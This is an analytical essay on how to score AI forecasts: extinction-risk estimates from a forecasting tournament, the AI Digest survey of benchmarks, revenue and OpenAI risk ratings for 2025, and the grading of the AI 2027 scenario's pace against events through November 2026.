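A forecast of AI risk combines how soon powerful AI will arrive with how dangerous it will be once it does. Errors in benchmark forecasts are mostly evidence about timing, so more data of the same kind would still provide little evidence about the danger. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that AI able to replace human labour cheaply had arrived by 2070, and to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100.

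| Chance of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| From AI, with no assumption about timing | 0.225% | 2% |
| From any cause, if such AI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |

These figures cover only the people who answered the follow-up survey, and the wording of the two questions differed slightly. Even so, they show how much of the disagreement could come from the pace of progress. If superforecasters accepted that they had been wrong about timing, they would raise their estimate more than fourfold, to 1%, which is still below the experts' estimate with no assumption about timing. The two groups' estimates start about nine times apart and are still six times apart when both groups assume the same date. Most of the disagreement is about what powerful AI would do, and a score on MATH provides very little evidence about that.

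Near-term questions also do little to distinguish the two camps if both give similar answers. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports much more agreement about near-term AI outcomes than about AI risk. The institute later brought together 22 people to look for better questions, ones that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. Some of them gave AI a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and others gave it a 0.12% chance.

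The tournament's next group of questions, including the one about Bostrom, resolves in 2030. A Yes on that question would strongly favour the experts, who gave it nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. A No would favour the superforecasters only slightly, by a factor of 1.09. The experts' 9% is the median of just five people's forecasts.

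## The AI Digest survey of forecasts for 2025

The forecasters in the 2022 tournament and most of the crowd in Steinhardt's contest underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. A survey at the end of 2024 collected forecasts from a group that expected much more progress. AI Digest, a website of explainers and demonstrations about AI, ran the survey with the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that writes forecasts and scenarios about advanced AI. Every question had the same deadline, 31 December 2025, so the organisers could score them all at once and censoring was not a problem.

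### Who answered

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that the survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents after filtering. The organisers promoted it on Twitter, on their mailing list and through their own networks. A forum post, *Predict 2025 AI capabilities (by Sunday)*, encouraged readers to pass the survey on to "AI public intellectuals". All questions were optional. The RE-Bench question received 380 answers, and the questions on revenue and public concern received 317 each.

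Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the results with the two organisers. Of the respondents, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave even odds of that happening by 2047. Three quarters of the AI Digest respondents thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

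The respondents volunteered, mostly because they already followed the organisers, so their answers are weak evidence of what AI professionals in general expected. But progress that only matched their forecasts would have been faster than most other groups predicted.

### Questions and outcomes

Five of the eleven questions were about benchmarks that the organisers considered relevant to automating AI research. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine learning problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and an expert's reference solution gets 1. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems from Python software projects, Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, and OSWorld has 369 everyday tasks on a desktop computer. FrontierMath has several hundred extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check.

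Four more questions were about whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings, which had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. One of these covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Of the last two questions, one was about the combined annualized revenue (one month's revenue times twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The other was about the share of Americans who tell the pollster Gallup that computers or technology are the country's most important problem.

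| Question | Baseline | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybersecurity risk rises to Medium | Low | 60% | Yes |
| CBRN risk rises to High | Medium | 30% | Yes |
| Model autonomy risk rises to Medium | Low | 65% | Yes |
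| Persuasion risk rises to High | Medium | 40% | Cancelled |
| Revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Public concern | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

Epoch AI concludes that respondents were mostly right about benchmarks, had mixed results on risk levels, underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern.

### The gain ratio

Epoch AI calls the SWE-bench forecast fairly close, and seven percentage points is a modest miss. But the baseline in the table is already 71.7%, so respondents were predicting only the last 16 points. The gain ratio compares the progress that followed with the progress they expected:

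gain ratio = (outcome − baseline) / (forecast − baseline)

A ratio of 1 means the score rose as much as forecast, 0.5 means half as much, and 0 means no progress. The ratio has no unit, so a scorer can average it across RE-Bench and the benchmarks scored as percentages, and it requires only a median forecast.

| Benchmark | Forecast gain | Actual gain | Gain ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.49 | 0.52 | 1.06 |
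| SWE-bench Verified | 16.3 points | 9.2 points | 0.56 |
| Cybench | 27.0 points | 47.0 points | 1.74 |
| OSWorld | 35.5 points | 48.1 points | 1.35 |
| FrontierMath | 16.0 points | 16.7 points | 1.04 |

The mean is 1.15 and the median is 1.06, so progress was slightly faster than forecast. But the standard error of the mean is about 0.19 even if the five benchmarks are independent, so the difference from 1 could easily be due to chance. The difference also comes almost entirely from Cybench, without which the mean is 1.01.

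The forecasts were about right on average, but individual forecasts were less accurate. The typical gain ratio was 0.33 away from 1, so actual gains differed from forecast gains by about a third. About a third of respondents also gave 80% intervals, and on the five benchmarks an average of 81% of those intervals contained the outcome. That looks much better than the Metaculus numeric questions scored in 2021, but with only five outcomes it is weak evidence of good calibration.

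The mean gain ratio is biased towards fast progress. A benchmark record can't fall, so the ratio can't go below 0, but it can go well above 2. If one benchmark gains twice as much as forecast and another gains half as much, their mean ratio is 1.25. Doubling and halving cancel out in the geometric mean, which is 1.08 for these five benchmarks.

A ceiling on the score can have the opposite effect. Epoch AI cites estimates that 5–10% of SWE-bench problems are faulty. If those problems are unsolvable, the best possible score is 90–95%, and the ratio could not have exceeded about 1.1 to 1.4. Respondents who forecast 88% could have been far too optimistic but only slightly too pessimistic.

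### Choosing the baseline

A little algebra shows what the baseline does:

gain ratio = 1 + (outcome − forecast) / (forecast − baseline)

The numerator is the difference between the result and the forecast, which does not depend on the baseline. As long as the baseline stays below the forecast, changing it affects how large the miss looks, but not whether progress was faster or slower than predicted. The choice of baseline barely affects FrontierMath, where the miss was under one point, but it affects SWE-bench more.

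The 71.7% for SWE-bench is the score OpenAI reported when it announced its o3 model in December 2024. Binksmith and colleagues did not count it, because o3 had five attempts at each problem and the rules allowed one. Under those rules, the best score was 55% when the survey opened and 62% by the end of December. Measured from 55%, respondents forecast a gain of 33 points and the actual gain was 25.9. The ratio of actual to forecast gain is therefore 0.78 from a baseline of 55% and 0.73 from 62%, compared with 0.56 from 71.7%.

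The argument for using 55% or 62% as the baseline is that the baseline and the outcome should follow the same rules. But many respondents had seen the o3 result and started from it, while others, judging by their written reasons, started from 55%, so no single baseline fits all of them. Progress was slower than forecast from any of these starting points. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* reports a similar overestimate in the project's own scenario.

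The organisers told respondents that the best score on Cybench was 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Correcting the baseline to 45% raises the gain ratio from 1.74 to 2.18, which makes the forecast look worse. But respondents who knew about the 45% would probably have forecast more than 62%. If they had added the same 27 points to the higher baseline, the ratio would be 1.37. A scorer who corrects a baseline should therefore consider how respondents would have changed their forecasts if they had known the correct figure.

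### Results that changed or were incomplete

Epoch AI first published an OSWorld result of 66.3% and later revised it to 72.6%. The revision doubled the forecast error from 6.3 to 12.6 points and raised the gain ratio from 1.18 to 1.35. Epoch AI had called the OSWorld forecast fairly close based on the lower figure. The revised result is also just above the 72.4% average for computer science students.

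Part of the difficulty is that OSWorld changed. Its maintainers altered most of the tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth depend on live web pages. A trader on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?*, a prediction market tied to the survey question, compared scores on the original test with those on its successor, OSWorld-Verified. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored up to 28% on the original and about 36% on the new version, while an OpenAI system dropped from 36% to about 31%. Lifland, who was in charge of resolving the survey's questions, initially wanted to estimate a score on the original test, but traders later understood that Verified scores would count. An eight-point difference would not have reversed the result, but the 48-point gain compares scores on two somewhat different tests.

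RE-Bench has a gap instead of a revision. The question specified all seven tasks, but the 1.13 comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of them. If x is its average score on the other two, the full score is

(5 × 1.13 + 2x) / 7

The full score reaches the forecast of 1.1 only if the two missing tasks average at least 1.03. If they stayed at the 2024 average of 0.61, the full score would be 0.98 and the gain ratio 0.76, which means slower progress than forecast. This estimate could also be too low, since nobody had published results for two stronger candidates, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

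| Change to one input | That benchmark's ratio | Mean of all five |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.15 |
| SWE-bench baseline of 55% | 0.78 | 1.20 |
| Cybench baseline of 45%, same forecast | 2.18 | 1.24 |
| OSWorld result of 66.3% | 1.18 | 1.12 |
| Two missing RE-Bench tasks at 0.61 | 0.76 | 1.09 |

The mean stays above 1 and the median stays between 1.04 and 1.06 throughout. Small corrections to the inputs affect these figures less than the choice of forecasters does.

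### Before and after o3

OpenAI announced o3 about three weeks after the survey opened. The model scored about 24% on FrontierMath, where the previous record was 2%. Binksmith and colleagues found that later respondents generally gave higher forecasts, and that o3 had already exceeded earlier respondents' median FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025.

According to Epoch AI, the median FrontierMath forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it, which implies medians of roughly 11% and 51%. The gain ratio, measured from the record each group knew, is about 4 for the early respondents and 0.6 for the late ones. The pooled median of 40% missed by less than a point because the two groups erred in opposite directions.

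More than half of the gain that surprised the early respondents had happened before 2025 began. The later respondents then overestimated the gain during 2025. Epoch AI's analyst made the same mistake in May 2025, expecting a score clearly above 50%, and blames it partly on overreacting to o3. Steinhardt had avoided this error in his second-year MATH forecast by assuming that progress would slow after a jump.

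Late respondents also had an advantage on the leaderboard. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists 138 ranked forecasters who answered before the o3 announcement and 275 who answered after it. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project came 8th among the early group but 41st overall, so only 8 of the top 41 had answered before the announcement, when about 14 would be expected from the group's size. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, still came third after registering her forecasts a week before the announcement.

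In early 2025, 7 to 15 people on Metaculus answered each of the same questions. Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* shows that their forecasts were higher on every benchmark.

| Benchmark | AI Digest forecast | Metaculus forecast | Gain ratio, AI Digest | Gain ratio, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.25 | 1.06 | 0.81 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 89.3% | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Cybench | 62% | 70.3% | 1.74 | 1.33 |
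| OSWorld | 60% | 70.8% | 1.35 | 1.04 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 65.7% | 1.04 | 0.40 |
| Mean | | | 1.15 | 0.82 |

Judged by the same outcomes and baselines, AI progress was a little faster than the AI Digest respondents predicted and clearly slower than the Metaculus group predicted. However, the Metaculus sample is tiny, and its members had a few more weeks of news.

### Adding revenue and public concern

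Revenue tends to grow by a multiple each year, and respondents' written reasons often mentioned growth of two or three times. A log scale suits such a quantity better than dollars do:

log gain ratio = ln(outcome / baseline) / ln(forecast / baseline)

The revenue forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, and reported revenue grew 6.5-fold. On a log scale, the ratio of actual to predicted growth is 1.52; in dollars it would be 2.27. For public concern, respondents expected the share to grow 4.4-fold, but it grew 1.4-fold, a ratio of 0.22 on the log scale.

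| Questions counted | Mean gain ratio | Median gain ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Five benchmarks | 1.15 | 1.06 |
| Benchmarks and revenue | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| Benchmarks and public concern | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| All seven | 1.07 | 1.06 |
| Benchmarks, revenue and concern as three equal categories | 0.97 | 1.15 |

The result depends on which questions are included and how they are weighted, even with no new facts about AI models. Adding revenue alone makes progress look clearly faster than forecast, while adding public concern alone makes it look exactly on pace. Weighting the three subjects equally, instead of the seven questions, lowers the mean to just below 1.

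The direction of the revenue surprise is fairly certain, but its size is not. The $4.7 billion baseline used an OpenAI figure from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion, which would make actual growth 4.8-fold. If respondents had applied their 3.4-fold growth to that baseline, they would have forecast almost $22 billion, and the ratio would be 1.27.

Some respondents may also have forecast total revenue for 2025 instead of annualized revenue in December. Cotra writes on Planned Obsolescence that she did, but she thinks it made no difference because she had just multiplied the baseline by a growth rate. Epoch AI reviewed 33 written reasons, of which nine clearly referred to annualized revenue and two to the full year.

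Anthropic and OpenAI also account for sales through cloud platforms differently. You and Bye (2026) note in *An update on AI’s most important number* that Anthropic books the full price the customer pays, while OpenAI books only its share. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Even with all of it excluded, the remaining $21 billion would exceed the forecast for all three companies.

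The result for public concern is much less robust. Measuring the baseline from September to December 2024 puts it at 0.38% and raises the ratio to 0.30. With the original baseline, using the 1% that Cotra reports for December 2025 instead of the 0.625% average gives a ratio of 0.54. Epoch AI suspects that many respondents picked a round number such as 1% or 2%. The Gallup category covers all technology, not only AI.

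### The risk ratings

Three of OpenAI's four risk questions resolved Yes. The gain ratio for a single yes/no question would be the outcome, 1 or 0, divided by the forecast probability. A calibrated forecaster would average 1, but individual values vary widely. The CBRN question, forecast at 30%, contributes 3.33, and an event forecast at 5% that occurred would contribute 20. Adding the three ratios individually to the seven numeric ones raises the overall mean from 1.07 to 1.40.

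A steadier method is to treat the risk questions as one group and divide the number of rises by the expected number. The probabilities for the three resolved questions add up to 1.55, so the ratio is 3/1.55, or 1.94. Including this ratio as an eighth item raises the overall mean only to 1.18. If the forecasts were calibrated and the questions independent, all three would resolve Yes about 12% of the time, so the result is suggestive at most.

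The organisers cancelled the fourth question, on persuasion, after OpenAI stopped rating that risk in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) moved persuasion outside the framework, to be handled through measures such as limits on political campaigning. Counting the question as a No would be wrong, because a Yes required a rating that OpenAI no longer gave. But the months before the change can still be scored. If the 40% chance was spread evenly over the year, about 11 percentage points of it fell before 15 April, and the rating did not rise in that time. A scorer can add 0.11 to the expected count and nothing to the observed count, as the analysis of the 2016 survey does for milestones that have not happened yet.

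| Treatment | Expected rises | Observed rises | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out persuasion | 1.55 | 3 | 1.94 |
| Count persuasion up to 15 April | 1.66 | 3 | 1.80 |
| Count persuasion as a No | 1.95 | 3 | 1.54 |
| Leave out persuasion and CBRN | 1.25 | 2 | 1.60 |

The usual rule is to leave out a cancelled question, which is fair if the reason for cancelling is unrelated to the likely answer. That is hard to establish here because the company being rated made the change. The Metaculus group gave persuasion a 52% chance of reaching High in early 2025, so the cancellation may have removed a probable Yes.

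The last row is included because the same update also changed the CBRN category. OpenAI replaced it with one for biological and chemical capabilities and redefined the High level. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected to call the CBRN question ambiguous as well, but the organisers later resolved it as Yes. They thus treated two questions affected by the same update differently, and the biggest surprise among the risk questions depends on their decision to resolve the CBRN question as Yes.

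OpenAI's reasons for the High rating make it an even weaker measure of capability. The *ChatGPT agent system card* says OpenAI lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and treated it as High as a precaution. The *GPT-5* system card gives the same explanation. Epoch AI draws a stronger conclusion from the outcome. It argues that respondents underestimated how much models could help non-experts, and that the later GPT-5.2 seems to have met the threshold. That may be right, but the rating alone shows only that OpenAI considered the danger serious enough to apply its safeguards.

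The other two rises came quickly, although many respondents had guessed that OpenAI would be slow to raise its ratings because doing so would attract scrutiny. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* raised model autonomy to Medium shortly after the survey closed, even though the model still did poorly on tests of real machine learning research. The *Deep research System Card* (2025) raised cybersecurity to Medium on 25 February. Both questions covered the whole of 2025, but their answers mostly reflect models that OpenAI had built, or nearly built, while the survey was still open.

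### Whether capability and social effects belong together

Binksmith and colleagues found that respondents' answers to most of the questions were positively correlated, so people who expected high scores on one benchmark also tended to expect larger changes elsewhere. This gives some support for netting the results into a single figure, because netting assumes one underlying rate of progress and the correlation would fit that assumption.

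The outcomes give little support to that assumption. Cotra was too optimistic on every benchmark except FrontierMath and far too pessimistic on revenue, so her benchmark errors would have been a misleading guide to her revenue error. You and Bye point out that revenue would keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving, because existing models are still reaching new customers. Public concern is even less closely tied to AI progress. People could worry less about AI because it is progressing slowly, because it is useful, or because inflation bothers them more.

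Averaging the results for the five benchmarks is reasonable because Epoch AI finds that models' scores on them are quite strongly correlated. That correlation also means the five benchmarks provide less information than five independent questions would. Revenue should be reported separately as a measure of commercial use, and the risk ratings are better reported as company decisions. Public concern should be left out when judging whether progress is faster or slower than predicted.

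The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says that models are becoming more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI quotes this remark and thinks the results largely support it, but acknowledges revenue as a possible counterexample. Revenue is the survey's only direct measure of usefulness, and it grew much faster than respondents with short timelines expected. Respondents overestimated public concern, but this isn't evidence that usefulness grew slowly, because a tool can be very useful without worrying anyone.

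The AI Futures Project draws a different inference, which it calls naive. The median respondent expected human-level machine intelligence in 2030 and the group was about right on benchmarks, so AI may be roughly on track for 2030. But respondents who expected it after 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as well as those who expected it sooner. Their forecasts scored slightly higher, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Someone can predict next year's benchmark scores accurately and still expect human-level machine intelligence to take a long time, if they think most of the work will remain after AI systems reach high scores.

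## The AI 2027 scenario graded against events

The AI Futures Project, which helped run the survey of forecasts for 2025, also grades its own predictions. In April 2025 it published AI 2027, a scenario about a fictional company, OpenBrain. OpenBrain's AI systems take over its coding by early 2027 and then its research. By the end of that year, they lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The scenario includes figures for benchmark scores, revenue, company valuations, computing power and the speed of AI research, so readers can check it against events.

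### What being behind the scenario means

AI 2027 describes a single path, so the scenario alone doesn't give an outcome a percentile. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by a member of the team, shows roughly where that path lay among the futures the team thought possible. It suggests treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". According to the post, Daniel Kokotajlo's median year for the "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves AI, had moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication, but the team kept 2027 because it was still his single most likely year. Other members had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

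On that reading, the authors thought there was about a four in five chance that events would move more slowly than the story, so falling behind it doesn't show that AI is progressing more slowly than they predicted. Kokotajlo's median gives a rough idea of how far behind he expected events to be. The scenario's date of mid-2027 was 2.25 years after publication and his median of mid-2028 was 3.25 years after, so a steady 69% of the scenario's pace would have matched his median. For a colleague with a median of mid-2031, the matching pace is 36%. A measured pace of 65% would be slightly slow for Kokotajlo and very fast for the colleague. This assumes that a later date means a uniformly slower path, but a forecaster could instead expect 2025 to go as written and the delays to come afterwards.

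A scenario written by choosing the most likely next event at every step can end well before the most likely end date. Suppose a scenario has five steps, each of which most likely takes 3 months but averages 6 because of occasional long delays. The scenario would end after 15 months. If the delays are gamma-distributed, the most likely total is 27 months, and the chance of finishing within 15 is only 3%. A reader raised this objection to AI 2027, whose timeline Lifland has described as close to most of its authors' most likely dates.

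### The pace multiplier

The authors' measure is the pace multiplier, which is 1 if reality keeps pace with the scenario, 2 if it moves twice as fast and 0.5 if it moves half as fast. For a level that both have reached, it is

pace multiplier = time the scenario took / time reality took

with both times counted from April 2025. OpenAI was worth $300 billion at that point. In the scenario, valuations reach $500 billion in June 2025, but OpenAI reached that level in October. Two months divided by six gives 0.33. Counting from the end of June to the start of October instead gives almost 0.5, because a few weeks matter a lot so soon after publication. Lifland has given the project's own figure as 44%.

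The same delay lowers the score less for events the scenario expected later. An event that comes two months late scores 0.67 if the scenario expected it after four months, and 0.9 if it expected it after eighteen. Events can therefore appear to be catching up with the scenario even when the delay in months hasn't changed.

The multiplier is a ratio of times rather than of gains, so it equals the gain ratio used for the 2025 survey if the scenario's path is a straight line. The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the AI Futures Project found that the best actual score was 74.5%. The gain was 2.5 points instead of 13, a ratio of 0.19. Progress on a computer-use benchmark was much closer to the scenario. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review written six months after the scenario was published, notes that a score passed the scenario's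 August figure on 3 October, which gives a multiplier between about 0.67 and 0.83, depending on the day in August.

### The first grading, in February 2026

In February 2026 the project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, using events up to the end of that year. It concluded that the quantitative measures had progressed at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. Averaging by category gave 58–66%, depending on the method. Across the 15 individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%.

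The two kinds of average differ because the categories are different sizes. Suppose there are K categories, and category c has n_c predictions with an average multiplier of m_c. Then

average over predictions = Σ n_c m_c / Σ n_c

average over categories = Σ m_c / K

and subtracting the second line from the first leaves

difference = cov(n, m) / n̄

where cov(n, m) is the covariance between a category's size and its pace, and n̄ is the average size. The average over predictions is higher whenever the larger categories are also the faster ones.

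That happened here because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and those were graded as mostly on pace. If those seven averaged exactly 1, the other eight must have averaged 0.53 to produce the overall 0.75. The next table keeps both group averages fixed and changes only the weight on computing power.

| Weight on computing power | Overall multiplier |
|---|---|
| None | 0.53 |
| One fifth, as one of five equal categories | 0.63 |
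| 7/15, by number of predictions | 0.75 |

A weight of one quarter gives the headline 65%. The computing figures are uncertain. The authors thought it most likely that no leading company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but they couldn't rule one out because companies disclose so little.

They preferred categories because they did not want computing power to dominate. Most of their uncertainty about future dates is about how capable a system a given amount of computing power will produce, and they can track capabilities directly. This is a good reason to give the seven predictions less weight. Another is correlation, since seven predictions with a correlation of 0.6 carry about as much information as 1.5 independent ones.

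Neither reason justifies giving every category the same weight. If capabilities matter most, then benchmarks and coding ability should count for more than valuations. Equal weights also give a lot of influence to the measure that the graders could observe least well, the speed-up that AI gives to AI research. They put the pace of that speed-up at just 17%. Assuming five equal categories, a number inferred from the subjects that the grading discusses, leaving this one out would raise the average from 65% to 77%. The argument for categories is a sound objection to counting predictions, but it doesn't make 65% the right answer.

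The result for coding ability depends instead on which forecast curve is used for comparison. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. At an 80% success rate, time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the authors' April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had originally published. That curve contained an error, and the authors say a newer version of their model would have given something in between.

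Both comparisons use the same data. The 0.66 figure is fairer for judging a public forecast, because readers in 2025 saw that curve. The 1.04 figure is more useful for deciding whether the reasoning behind the forecast needs to change, because a plotting error isn't evidence about AI. Switching between them changes the overall result by almost 8 points when five categories are weighted equally.

### Why a lower starting point makes the pace look slow

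The 17% figure led to criticism of the headline average. One critic argued that the speed-up of AI research was the most important component of the forecast, and that benchmark scores and data centre construction, which had less to do with real-world ability, were raising the average. Lifland replied that the 17% was an educated guess, and that it was so low mostly because the authors had changed their minds about the situation in April 2025.

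The AI Futures Project wrote the scenario before METR published a trial in which experienced programmers took longer with AI tools than without them. It later lowered its estimate of how much AI had been helping in early 2025, and its estimate for the end of 2025 was then about what it had originally assumed for the start of the story. In a reply to readers, it said this "arguably" made the grading "unfairly harsh".

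A little algebra separates the starting level from the rate of change. Suppose the scenario's speed-up starts at a and rises by g a month, while the real one starts at a′ and rises by g′. After t months, reality has reached the level that the scenario had after (a′ + g′t − a)/g months. Dividing by t gives

pace multiplier = g′/g − (a − a′)/(g·t)

The first term compares the rates of change. The second subtracts the error in the starting level, as a share of the scenario's predicted gain.

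If the actual and predicted rates of progress were equal, as Kokotajlo suggested they roughly were, a multiplier of 0.17 after nine months means that the starting error was 83% of the predicted gain. Progress would then be about seven and a half months behind the scenario but moving at the predicted pace. Because elapsed time is in the denominator, the multiplier would rise to about 0.55 by August 2026 and 0.64 by January 2027 without any change in that pace.

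Lifland is therefore right that 17% doesn't mean AI research is speeding up at a sixth of the predicted rate. Treating it as a steady pace would move the scenario's January 2027 milestone to 2035, whereas a fixed delay of seven and a half months would move it to August 2027. The critic still has a point, because the measure that drives the rest of the scenario is seven and a half months behind schedule. The authors accept this and say only that "pace" is an unnatural way to describe it.

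### The August 2026 regrading

By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had raised the estimate to roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures were included and how they were combined. Some of the rise came from events, but the set of predictions had also changed. The update dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025, and it skipped a prediction about the computing budget of DeepCent, the scenario's leading Chinese company, for lack of data. It also estimated the research speed-up separately for public and internal AI systems, where earlier grading had used one number for both.

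Most of these changes are reasonable. A prediction for mid-2025 is weak evidence of the pace in 2026, and separate estimates for public and internal systems match the scenario better. But the benchmark predictions included the SWE-bench miss, one of the slowest results in February, so removing them raises the average whether or not AI has sped up.

The next table shows the rough size of each effect. It starts from five equal categories that average 65% and makes one change at a time.

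| Change | Effect on the average |
|---|---|
| Drop benchmarks, if they stood at 50% | +4 points |
| Drop benchmarks, if they stood at 19% | +11 points |
| Valuations catch up with the scenario | +6 points |
| Research speed-up rises from 17% to 55% with an unchanged delay | +8 points |
| Add a category that shows no progress | −11 points |

Only the change in valuations clearly reflects an event. In early 2026 valuations rose from 44% of the scenario's pace to about on trend, according to Lifland, and revenue moved further ahead. The research speed-up would have gained its 8 points just from the passage of time. The last row corresponds to public attention to AI, which was the authors' biggest error in August and is not among February's main findings. The survey chosen to measure it showed no progress, although the authors thought people were paying more attention to AI than a year earlier.

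Whether public attention is counted could explain much of the published range. If time horizons stayed at 1.04, computing power was on pace, revenue and valuations together stood at 1.08, and the research speed-up was 0.55, the average would be 73% with public attention at zero and 92% without it. Members of the project later considered leaving it out of their tracking because public awareness doesn't affect how fast AI improves. Excluding it for that reason is sensible when estimating dates, but they adopted the argument only after the prediction had failed.

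The rise from 65% to 70–90% is therefore weak evidence that progress sped up in 2026. A cleaner comparison would grade the predictions common to both rounds at each date and add the new ones separately. Statisticians use a similar method when the goods in a price index change.

The qualitative results were also less favourable than in February. The AI Futures Project considered the section on early 2026, about the automation of coding, very accurate. The section on mid-2026 was less accurate. The AI Futures Project saw no sign that the Chinese government was merging the country's AI projects or making computing power a priority, as it does in the scenario. But it found that Chinese models were about seven months behind the best American ones, close to the scenario's six months.

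### One indicator against the rest in November 2026

On 5 November 2026 METR published a study of Anthropic. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff had spent eleven weeks there, interviewing employees and examining internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that the company's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

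Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues converted these figures into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). The conversion works if AI accounts for 80% of the increase on a log scale, since 2^0.8 = 1.74. AI progress reaches this speed in the scenario five months later than it did in reality, so reality was ahead on this measure. Nineteen months after publication, reality had covered twenty-four months of the story, a pace multiplier of about 1.26.

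This was much more surprising relative to the authors' own recent forecasts. In August, even their most aggressive model had given a less than 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. On the scale from −1 to +1, that is a signed surprise of at least +0.92. Unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress, all the authors now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They define this as an AI so good that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Three months earlier, their median forecasts for full automation of coding, an easier milestone, had been November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030.

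There is a strong case for giving the speed-up extra weight because it drives the scenario. If AI makes AI research faster, every later date moves closer, whereas a company's valuation can rise or fall without affecting research. The measure was also chosen before the result was known, since studies of how much AI speeds up research headed a February list of things to track.

A speed-up in overall progress also implies a much larger speed-up for researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from using more computing power for training. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the rate of overall progress. She uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour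 and experiments matter equally, progress on algorithms grows with the square root of labour, so the speed-up for researchers is the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times. She raises this to perhaps 10 because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12. Kokotajlo's median estimate in August had been a doubling for coding alone.

The measurement is much less certain than the mechanism. METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analysis choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

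Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much stronger the full case is than the public one.

At least part of the rise may have other explanations. Much of it came with Mythos, an Anthropic model released in preview in April 2026. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written before METR's study, that Anthropic had been behind on the index and might only have been catching up. Anthropic might also have increased its training compute by an unusually large amount, which would bring future progress forward without making the later rate sustainable.

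In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that a single jump at Mythos, with no change in the rate of progress, could explain the public models alone. He argues that internal models rule this out. A jump followed by a smaller acceleration is still possible. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and a trend 1.63 times as steep afterwards, and found that this fits the data quite well.

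Whether reality was ahead of the scenario depends on which of these estimates is right. In the scenario, AI speeds up work on algorithms by a factor of 1.9 at the end of 2026. Cotra's figures imply that algorithms account for between half and two thirds of progress, which would make the scenario's overall speed-up 1.45 to 1.6.

| Estimate of the total acceleration | AI-driven part, at 80% | Compared with 1.45–1.6 |
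|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, 2.0 | 1.74 | Ahead |
| Index, Anthropic's models only, 1.9 | 1.67 | Slightly ahead |
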